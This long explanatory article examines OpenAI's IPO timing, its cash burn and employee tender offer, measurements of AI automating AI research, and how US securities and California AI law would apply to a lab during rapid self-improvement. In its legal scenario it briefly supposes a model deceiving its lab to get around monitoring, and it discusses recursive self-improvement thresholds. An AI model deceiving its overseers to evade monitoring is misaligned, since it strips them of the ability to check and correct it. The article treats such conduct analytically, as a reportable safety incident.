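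Suppliers have more reason than most lenders to help, because they get some of the money back as sales. Amazon sells cloud computing, and its $50 billion was two and a half times what OpenAI was seeking from all its investors in the autumn. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, describes Microsoft as both OpenAI's partner and its landlord. The investors from the United Arab Emirates were also offering OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. In return for such deals, OpenAI gives up some bargaining power, because it is harder to take business away from a supplier that also owns a share of the company.

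Partners can also build the data centres and rent them to OpenAI. According to Stan, this is how OpenAI's projected spending could rise between February and July while its projected burn fell from $305 billion to $278 billion. The partner pays for the land, buildings and chips, and OpenAI pays rent later. That rent has to cover the partner's interest and profit, so OpenAI may well pay more in the end. OpenAI is also committed to the rent for years, which makes it harder to cut spending if revenue disappoints.

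This arrangement passes some of OpenAI's risk to companies that have their own lenders. In July the rating agency S&P cut its rating of Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with data-centre capacity, and named OpenAI as a credit risk, according to another Wallstreetcn headline. A lower rating usually makes borrowing more expensive, and Oracle would want to recover the extra cost from its tenants.

### What the tender offer did

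OpenAI also faces a demand for cash from employees, whom it pays partly in shares. Altman's message ended with a tender offer at $687.69 a share, which addressed this demand. Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity* that employees of private companies may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any to pay it. The longer a company delays its IPO, the more of its employees are in this position, and the more likely they are to press for a listing or leave for a rival.

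Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg, reports that current and former employees had sold about $7 billion of shares by August, at a valuation of $852 billion. At Altman's price that is about 10 million shares, or 0.8% of the company. Some employees may not have qualified. Fortune (2024) reports that in a 2024 sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank, staff could take part only if OpenAI had issued them stock units more than two years earlier. A similar rule in 2026 would have left out recent hires, and OpenAI had been growing fast.

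Sales like this had become routine. Wilson cites The Information's count of at least eight at OpenAI in five years, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. But staff were not desperate to sell. In October 2025 OpenAI let them sell more than $10 billion of stock, and they sold less than that (Fortune, 2025). They sold $6.6 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The same article suggests that some Anthropic employees kept their shares in an early 2026 sale because they expected a better price after an IPO. If OpenAI's staff thought the same, they would still want a listing after a tender offer.

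OpenAI raised no money from the tender offer. In an IPO a company normally sells new shares and keeps the proceeds, whereas in a tender offer employees sell existing shares and keep the money. Outside investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital bought the employees' shares in earlier sales. This time OpenAI bought them with its own funds, as 赵 explains in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*. The $7 billion it spent would have covered nearly two months of its cash burn. The offer therefore gave staff less reason to want an early listing and the company slightly more.

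### A faster takeoff could cost more

Altman gave the prospect of a takeoff as a reason to delay the IPO and the cost of computing as a reason to list sooner. But the prospect of a takeoff could also increase OpenAI's need for cash, because a takeoff would require a lot of computing. As long as people do the research, a laboratory with more chips than its researchers can use gains little by buying more. If AI systems could do the research well, a laboratory could add to its research staff by adding computing power. It would also have to worry about a rival with more money doing the same.

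Altman's preference for staying private is much easier to afford if the takeoff is short. After the burn for 2026 and the share purchase, OpenAI would have about $70 billion of the March money left at the end of the year, plus $11 billion from the autumn round. If a takeoff tripled its burn to $11.25 billion a month, six months would cost $67.5 billion, which OpenAI could just about pay while staying private. Two years would cost $270 billion, more than twice what Anthropic raised in the largest IPO on record.

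In a short takeoff, OpenAI would have to use the capacity it already had or pay other companies to give up theirs, because it could not order and build a data centre in six months. To have more capacity ready, it would need to raise the money and place the orders well beforehand. If only the stock market could supply enough money, OpenAI would have to list before the takeoff, and would then be a public company during the period when Altman saw reasons to be private.

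OpenAI might avoid this if AI found methods that get more from the same chips, or brought in so much revenue that OpenAI needed less outside money. Private investors who believed a takeoff was coming might also pay almost any price for a share. The autumn round is a reason to doubt that last possibility, because OpenAI could not quickly raise $20 billion even though it had already said publicly that it expected AI to do a significant part of its research by March 2028. Investors might change their minds if they saw clearer signs of a takeoff, but OpenAI would need their money before then.

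## What it would mean for AI to build AI, and how OpenAI measures it

Altman and investors would have to judge from early signs whether a takeoff is coming. Using AI to build AI is too common to be such a sign, because by 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using AI throughout the working day. Altman's argument is about a rarer case, in which one improvement in AI brings the next one sooner.

### Four degrees of automation

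In its mildest form, AI building AI means that AI writes code and fixes bugs for a researcher who has already decided what to build. AI may also run the experiments, launching training runs, watching them for faults and reporting the results. It could go further and choose the research directions, deciding which ideas get scarce computing power and which results to believe. In the most extreme form, AI produces its own successor, from the first idea to the finished model, with no people involved.

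In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's researchers relied heavily on AI for code and experiments, and kept the choice of direction for themselves. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about its own laboratory, the company wrote that people "still set our research priorities" and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of the text that its coding agents produced. (A coding agent is an AI system that carries out many steps of programming work by itself.)

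In at least one case, AI has done part of the work of producing a model. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training is the later part of training, which turns a raw model into a usable product. Because Luna was smaller than Sol, Sol had not built its own successor.

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including code and experiments, under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would advance AI research "under human supervision". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, has a more ambitious vision of "a whole research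 lab in a data center", Heaven (2026) reported in March in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. Such a system would presumably choose many of its own research directions.

Besides the automated researcher, Altman and Pachocki's essay of 8 June sets OpenAI the goals of speeding up economic growth and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do most of what people can). They wanted the automated researcher to remain steerable and accountable, and they wanted an international body that could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown in the most advanced AI development while safety work caught up. 赵 summarises the essay at length in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*, and TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its headline from it.

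On the same day, Altman told staff that a fast takeoff might be a reason to stay private and told the public that it might be a reason to slow down. The essay was also good publicity. In the Chinese commentary *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), 新智元 doubts that OpenAI published it on the day of the filing by coincidence, since the company also issued a grand statement of purpose when it reorganised in 2025.

### The point at which OpenAI would call it RSI

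OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is the company's policy for checking its models for dangerous abilities. It sets two formal thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity for a new model.

A model reaches the High level in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a higher security standard.

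A model reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI counts a model as meeting this definition if it does either of two things. The first is to work as a superhuman research scientist. The second is to bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with the laboratory keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

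Taken strictly, "fully automated" research means AI building its successor without people, so only the far end of the scale would count as RSI. But a laboratory where people still chose the research directions could pass the speed test if AI sped up their work enough. In September, OpenAI used the term more loosely, writing of "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI", as if self-improvement came in degrees.

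GPT-5.6 fell short of High in June. OpenAI announced in September that it had met the intern goal, but meeting that goal did not automatically put a later model over the High threshold. The intern goal concerns which tasks a system can do, while High depends on how much the system helps the people around it, and an intern is also junior to a mid-career engineer.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

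Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) traces the idea of a feedback loop to a computing pioneer who predicted in 1966 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", causing an "intelligence explosion".

Whether that happens depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better AI does more of the research, so the next improvement arrives sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last.

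In a simple model, a laboratory keeps its staff and chips fixed, each new generation of AI multiplies its research effort by *f*, and each generation takes *d* times as much work as the one before. The time between generations then changes by a factor of *d/f* with each generation.

If *f* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, the factor is 0.75. A first generation that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes 9 months, then 6.75, then about 5. In the formula, an unlimited number of generations fits into 48 months. A real laboratory would hit some other limit first, but progress would be very fast by then. If *d* is 3 instead, the gaps grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, so progress slows. AI doubles the research effort with each generation in both cases, so a large boost from AI isn't enough to show which case a laboratory is in.

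In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first two links determine *f* and the last determines *d*. In November, Davidson thought the evidence for the first link had become much stronger. He was less sure of the second because researchers need chips to test their ideas. He considered a runaway loop "far from inevitable".

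Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard formula from economics for that second link. It treats labour and computing for experiments as equally important:

research effort = √(labour × computing)

With the same chips, a laboratory therefore needs four times the labour to double its research effort. This can make the gaps grow instead of shrink. If each generation of AI doubled labour instead of effort, *f* would be only 1.41. With *d* at 1.5, the gaps would then grow from 12 months to 12.7 and then 13.5.

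### What holds research back

OpenAI's experience suggests that its researchers could use more chips than they have. In August the company restricted where they could run Astra, a new model, for security reasons. The following week, the computing they used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. They quickly moved chips to other models, making up for about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had other experiments waiting.

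A large training run can take weeks or months, and a good idea does not speed up a run already under way. Suppose, for illustration, that the final training run took eight weeks of the 20-week generation in OpenAI's speed test. If AI did everything else instantly, the generation would still take eight weeks. That is 2.5 times as fast as before, but only half the speedup the test requires. To pass, OpenAI would also have to shorten the run, either with more chips or with methods that need less computing.

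Agents also fail at some of the work. The title of OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), refers to their uneven abilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. As agents take over what they do well, people spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, which OpenAI expects to become the important bottlenecks.

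### What a 46% success rate is worth

In the November figures, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is a share of tasks, though a reader might mistake it for a 46% cut in the time research takes.

If AI had removed 46% of the time researchers' work takes, and needed no time itself, they could work at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. In general, removing a share *s* of the time lets researchers work at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, so AI would have to remove 90% of the time to make them ten times as fast.

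But the share of tasks that agents complete is higher than the share of time they save. A hundred tasks of three hours each amount to 300 hours of work. If agents complete 46 of them, they do 138 hours of that work. Researchers can't know beforehand which 46 will succeed, so they have to write instructions and check results for all hundred. At half an hour per task, that takes 50 hours, leaving a saving of 88 hours, or 29%. If tasks of this kind fill half of a researcher's week, AI saves about 15% of the week, and the researcher works 1.17 times as fast. The half-hour and the half-week are guesses, but any realistic values would put the figure well below 1.85.

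The tasks are not a fair sample of research either, because researchers probably hand over the work they expect agents to manage. Agents do worse on longer tasks, completing 35% of those that would take a person four to eight hours. These times are OpenAI's estimates. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

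The calculation can also understate how much agents help. An agent that fails may leave useful work behind, and one that succeeds after a hint from a person still saves time. Agents can also run experiments overnight that nobody would otherwise have tried, and the ceiling of 1.85 applies only if researchers do the same work as before.

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller amount. By Cotra's formula, 1.85 times the labour with the same chips gives 1.36 times the research effort. Better methods are also only part of progress, because companies train new models with more computing power too. If methods and computing power each account for half of normal progress, improving methods 1.36 times as fast makes overall progress about 18% faster. With 1.17 times the labour, the gain is about 4%.

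Cotra estimates how much labour it would take to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers would have to improve their methods two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. OpenAI's speed test requires five times the pace. On the same assumptions, with progress split equally between methods and computing, methods would have to improve nine times as fast, which would take about 81 times the labour. The arithmetic is crude, but AI that only made OpenAI's researchers 1.85 times as fast would leave the company far short of that threshold.

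### What OpenAI's leaders could see in June

Outsiders had fairly little evidence to judge by when Altman wrote to his staff. The best-known public measure was the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This does not mean the model works for that long, or can do everything a person could do in that time.

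By the spring METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models' time horizons precisely. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 tasks of eight hours or longer to 31. In March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had estimated rather than measured how long people would need for many of the longest tasks, and the best models were now completing most of the collection. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that prediction was much too low.

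OpenAI's leaders had access to better evidence, since the company's later posts cover the months before June. In March, its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Until June, its agents together ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked, and by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. OpenAI may have calculated some of these figures only afterwards, but its staff would have noticed the trend. When Altman wrote of a "potential" takeoff, agents were taking on much more work each month but still failing most of the longer tasks.

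### The measurements since September

By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for almost 25 hours for each day that a person worked. As eWeek points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends six hours on a one-hour job raises the figure as much as one that does six hours' worth of work in that time.

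Spending has the same weakness. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's November figure was $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI runs its own models, so its costs are probably lower. It also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who maintain the computing systems.

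In its September post, OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind in August than in January, and the growth was especially clear in technical help and monitoring. Researchers asked fewer questions in an internal support channel, and one team stopped holding regular help sessions because attendance had fallen. But over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

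In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI had acquired much more computing power over that period, so it could not credit the rise to agents alone.

METR replaced its overstretched task collection in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the best models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in September 2027, and about three and a half working months by March 2028, OpenAI's deadline for the automated researcher.

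| Measure | Before June 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided (EconoTimes) | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided (EconoTimes) | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Agent running time for each human workday (OpenAI) | Less than one workday | 3.1 workdays in mid-August |
| Median researcher's use of AI per day, at list prices (OpenAI) | Modest in January | Over $600 in mid-August, $2,400 in the November post |
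| METR's time horizon for the best public model (Cotra; Kinniment and colleagues) | About 12 hours in March | Up to 27 hours in November, on a new set of tasks |

That projection holds only for tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. METR therefore also tested judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of AI research, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction depends on this kind of judgement, so a model could have a time horizon of several months and still need people to tell it what to work on. However, Kinniment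 and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### Signs of a fast takeoff

Since Altman set no threshold, he could have had any of these measures in mind, or none. The most direct evidence would be how fast models improve. METR studied this at Anthropic in the autumn, with access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that models' abilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. It based the public estimate on an index that combines scores from many tests, and OpenAI included a similar index in its November post.

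Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace because of AI. She wrote that, by simple extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the speed-up kept compounding. She had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted report.

Outsiders cannot check the crucial step of attributing faster progress to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in Epoch's index in April 2024, when agents did far less research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models,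 which people had developed.

Anthropic's doubling is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's success rates. By Cotra's arithmetic, the doubling takes about ten times the labour, and Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times, while agents at OpenAI were still failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Anthropic may have been well ahead, agents may help in ways that success rates don't measure, or AI may have caused less of the doubling than METR believed.

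Altman could check whether the gap between comparable improvements keeps shrinking while staff and chips grow no faster than before. A single burst of human ingenuity would not produce that pattern, and it would mean *d/f* is below 1. He would need at least three improvements in a row, because two give only one gap. He would also have to include unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

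Earlier signs would have to come from the work that agents do, such as completing multi-day tasks without help or proposing research directions that experienced researchers choose to follow. These would be weaker evidence of a takeoff, but Altman would have them in time to act. OpenAI's speed test requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, and a company that waited for that before postponing its IPO might already have listed.

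In practice, OpenAI's leaders might not wait for any formal test. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September, the week the company published its first measurements, Pachocki warned that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down. Anthropic considers a doubling of the pace dramatic, while OpenAI sets its Critical level at five times. Altman could have judged a takeoff to be fast at either figure, or well before the pace had doubled.

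## How public-company rules would bind a lab during rapid self-improvement

Even if Altman expected a fast takeoff, he would need a reason to prefer that OpenAI stay private during it. In the quoted parts of his June message, he says only that there "might be good reasons". His earlier comments about shareholders suggest what he had in mind, and US securities law shows how much a listing would have restricted him.

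### What Altman had said about public shareholders

At an event in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, Altman said OpenAI would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely" once it developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Bloomberg News' *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Is Staying Private So It Can Make ‘Strange’ Decisions* (2023) also quotes him as saying there was a non-trivial chance of "a very strange decision someday". He was answering a question about owning no OpenAI shares, but Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*, presented his answer as the reason for staying private. He also said "I don't want to be sued", according to the Reuters report of the event, reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO Has No IPO Plan Due To 'Strange' Company Structure*.

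OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion then. By late 2025 it needed far more money, and Altman had become more ambivalent about going public. In November, according to Fortune (2025), he said he occasionally wished OpenAI were listed, so that people who predicted its failure could bet against the shares and lose. In December a podcast interviewer asked whether he was excited to run a public company. He answered "0%" and said a listing would be "really annoying" in some ways, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*.

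He also expected OpenAI to "cross all of the shareholder limits" eventually. He probably meant the rule that a private company with more than $10 million in assets must report to the public, much as a listed one does, once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Staff who received their shares as pay mostly don't count. An older limit of 500 shareholders was about to force Google to publish its accounts when it filed for its IPO in April 2004. OpenAI might therefore have to publish its accounts even if it never lists its shares.

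### A reconstruction of the "good reasons"

Any list of Altman's reasons is a reconstruction. He may have wanted the freedom to give up revenue, for instance by withdrawing a product and moving its chips to research or safety work, without causing the share price to fall. His 2023 remark supports this explanation more than any other. He may have wanted to keep a breakthrough from rivals and hostile governments. He may also have feared lawsuits over OpenAI's statements about a technology whose course nobody could predict.

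Dealing with governments is another possibility. According to Ma, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI still had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on cooperation between AI companies and governments. But this was three months after the June message, and his thinking may have changed by then.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Each year, a listed company files three quarterly reports and an annual report with audited accounts. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, quarterly reports are due 40 days after the quarter ends for larger, established companies and 45 days for all others. A company in its first year on the market generally has 45 days. Besides giving the figures, the company must discuss any known trend that is reasonably likely to materially affect its results. The chief executive and finance chief personally certify each report and can go to prison for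 knowingly certifying a false one.

These duties may soon get lighter. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, as Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) sets out. Two weeks later it proposed exempting newly listed companies from some of its strongest disclosure rules for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026). Six-monthly reporting was still a proposal on 24 November, when Wharton academics argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits of the change and understated the harms.

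A public company must report some events within four business days, on a form called an 8-K, instead of waiting for its next quarterly report. These events include signing or ending a major contract, the departure of a director or top executive, a large write-down, and a cyberattack that the company judges to be material. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could well count as such a cyberattack, though the US Attorney General can allow a delay in reporting to protect national security or public safety. The list does not include research breakthroughs or decisions to pause a product.

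Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. American law does not impose a general duty on companies to publish material information as soon as it arises. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a company's silence is not misleading if it has no specific duty to speak. Stock exchanges have stricter rules. Nasdaq requires its listed companies to release material news promptly except in unusual circumstances, and it can halt trading in the shares of a company that doesn't. But investors generally cannot sue a company for breaking an exchange's rule.

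Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), an executive of a listed company who deliberately gives material information to a fund manager or analyst must release it to the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company has about a day to publish the information. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to the company's own staff or to people who have agreed to keep the information secret. Altman could still send staff a message like the June one after a listing, but employees who learned something material from it couldn't trade the company's shares until the information was public.

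Risk factors are the section of a company's filings that lists what could go wrong. They fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, while SpaceX's had 38 pages of them out of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The SEC's chairman calls these lists "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" in Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). According to the same source, companies write so many mainly to defend themselves against shareholders who later complain that nobody warned them.

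A risk factor can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook because it had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when one firm already had. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the point. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that Nasdaq has since asked the SEC to state that risk factors are only forward-looking. Such a rule would make these lawsuits harder.

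### Lawsuits, and why an IPO is the riskiest moment

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements and half-truths about any company's shares, listed or not. A person who sues under it must have bought or sold shares, and must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Fewer people trade a private company's shares, so it faces fewer potential claims.

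The rules for an IPO are stricter. If the registration statement contains a material error, people who bought the shares sold under it can sue the company without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the offering price. After an IPO the size of Anthropic's, a company could in theory owe them tens of billions of dollars.

Forecasts are a particular legal risk. Since 1995 a legal "safe harbour" has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecast qualifies if the company labels it as one and attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. A listed OpenAI could repeat its expectation that AI will do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and be fairly safe from such lawsuits if that proved wrong. But Congress excluded statements made in connection with an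 IPO. If OpenAI put the same sentence in its IPO prospectus, it would have to rely on an older court doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading.

Forecasts would matter most to investors during a takeoff, when last year's accounts would be a poor guide to next year. These rules therefore give Altman a better argument against holding an IPO during a takeoff than against already being listed when one begins. He writes of delaying an IPO, which fits the first argument, and of being private "during that time", which fits the second.

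### A lab speeds up its research and pauses a product

Suppose a lab went public on Nasdaq in late 2026 and has revenue of $50 billion a year. On Monday 5 April 2027, its staff conclude that a new model has tripled the pace of their research. On Thursday 8 April, the board decides to pause a coding product that brings in a tenth of the lab's revenue. The pause will last three months, partly to free the product's chips for research and partly because the product runs on the new model, which the board doesn't yet trust.

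Both facts are probably material. The pause will cost $1.25 billion, a tenth of one quarter's revenue. The value of the speed-up is uncertain, and courts judge uncertain events by both their probability and their size. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the discovery gives it a one-in-ten chance of doubling in value, that chance is worth $100 billion.

Even so, the laboratory has no duty to the SEC to announce the speed-up that week. The laboratory and any staff who know about the speed-up must stop trading its shares unless it first discloses what it knows. The pause doesn't require an 8-K by itself, but if it ended a major customer's contract, the laboratory would have to report the termination by Wednesday 14 April. Customers would notice the pause at once anyway, and Nasdaq would want an explanation if the share price moved sharply.

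The laboratory could get into trouble over how it explained a pause in its product. It could announce the pause without giving a reason, but if it blamed routine maintenance, or gave the shortage of chips as the whole reason, investors could call that a half-truth. It could brief a government agency in confidence, because Regulation FD doesn't cover disclosures to officials, and it would not have to publish classified information. If its chief executive privately told a fund manager about the speed-up, the laboratory would have to disclose it publicly.

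The quarterly report is due on Monday 17 May, 39 days after the board's decision. Its accounts stop at 31 March, but its discussion of trends has to cover the pause, which will cut the current quarter's revenue. The laboratory would also have to update its risk factors. If AI was already speeding up its research faster than it could check the results, it could no longer warn only that this "might" happen. It could still withhold the method, the measurements and the model's name. If it reported every six months instead, with the same 45 days to file, its next report would not be due until 16 August, 130 days after the decision.

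A misleading statement could bring lawsuits from both buyers and sellers. Someone who bought shares after hearing about "maintenance" might sue when the lost revenue came out, and someone who sold in April might sue when the speed-up came out and the price jumped. A laboratory that kept quiet would be much safer from both kinds of suit. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even from a report that should have included the information, though the SEC can still act.

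| | Private laboratory | Listed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the pause in public | No duty | No general SEC duty, but Nasdaq expects material news promptly |
| Reporting the lost revenue | To investors whose contracts give them a right to the figures | To everyone, by 17 May |
| Briefing one large investor | Allowed, usually in confidence | Allowed only if the investor agrees to secrecy, and the investor then can't trade |
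| Selling new shares that month | Must tell the buyers, who can sign confidentiality agreements | Must tell the public |
| Likely lawsuits | From the few people who traded with it or on its word | From anyone who traded after a misleading statement, often as a group |

The difference in how public and private companies can sell shares matters most for OpenAI, because a takeoff might greatly increase its need for money. A listed company can keep a discovery fairly quiet as long as it doesn't need cash, while a private one can raise money by showing the discovery to a few investors without telling the public.

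Even a private company can't freely trade on its secrets. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin treatments, for buying back shares from employees at low prices without telling them that outside investors had valued the company much more highly. OpenAI also bought shares from its employees in 2026. If its leaders had known of a takeoff and hidden it from the employees who were selling, they would have risked the same kind of case.

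Once OpenAI is listed, investors could argue that its published safety policy had misled them if it carried on developing a model past the Critical level without the safeguards the policy promises.

### Duties that apply to private labs anyway

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to large AI developers whether or not they are publicly traded. They must publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries could cover a model that sped up the lab's research but never went on sale.

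The act also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The speed-up in the example would not count by itself, but the model deceiving the laboratory to get around its monitoring would count if this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. If the board had paused the product for that reason, the laboratory would have to tell the state by 20 April, almost four weeks before its quarterly report.

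These reports are confidential, so the state would learn about the danger before investors did, and investors might never learn about it. The act forbids materially false statements to the public about catastrophic risk, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI.

OpenAI also signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors might hear of a research speed-up long before shareholders do. But the government has less power to act against a company for breaking a voluntary commitment than for breaking securities law.

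### Who controls OpenAI, and what a listing would leave alone

In 2023, Altman worried partly that shareholders would object to strange decisions, but OpenAI's structure gives them little power to stop one. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, appoints the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint those directors. Under the agreement, the Foundation keeps control as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N. An IPO would dilute the Foundation's financial stake, which was worth $130 billion after the reorganisation, but would not by itself change who appoints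 the board, because that power doesn't depend on the size of the stake.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the Delaware terms bar the PBC's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. A Foundation safety committee can order OpenAI to halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A listed OpenAI could therefore pause a product on safety grounds without regard to shareholders' losses. It is less clear that the rule would cover pausing a product only to free its chips for research, since that may be an ordinary business decision.

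Critics doubt that the Foundation is independent. Transformer pointed out that the two boards were almost identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Delaware's conditions, published in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the head of the safety committee, did not sit on the PBC's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, was still asking for better evidence that the company was keeping to its mission. But if the Foundation is weak, Altman and his fellow directors hold the power, not public shareholders.

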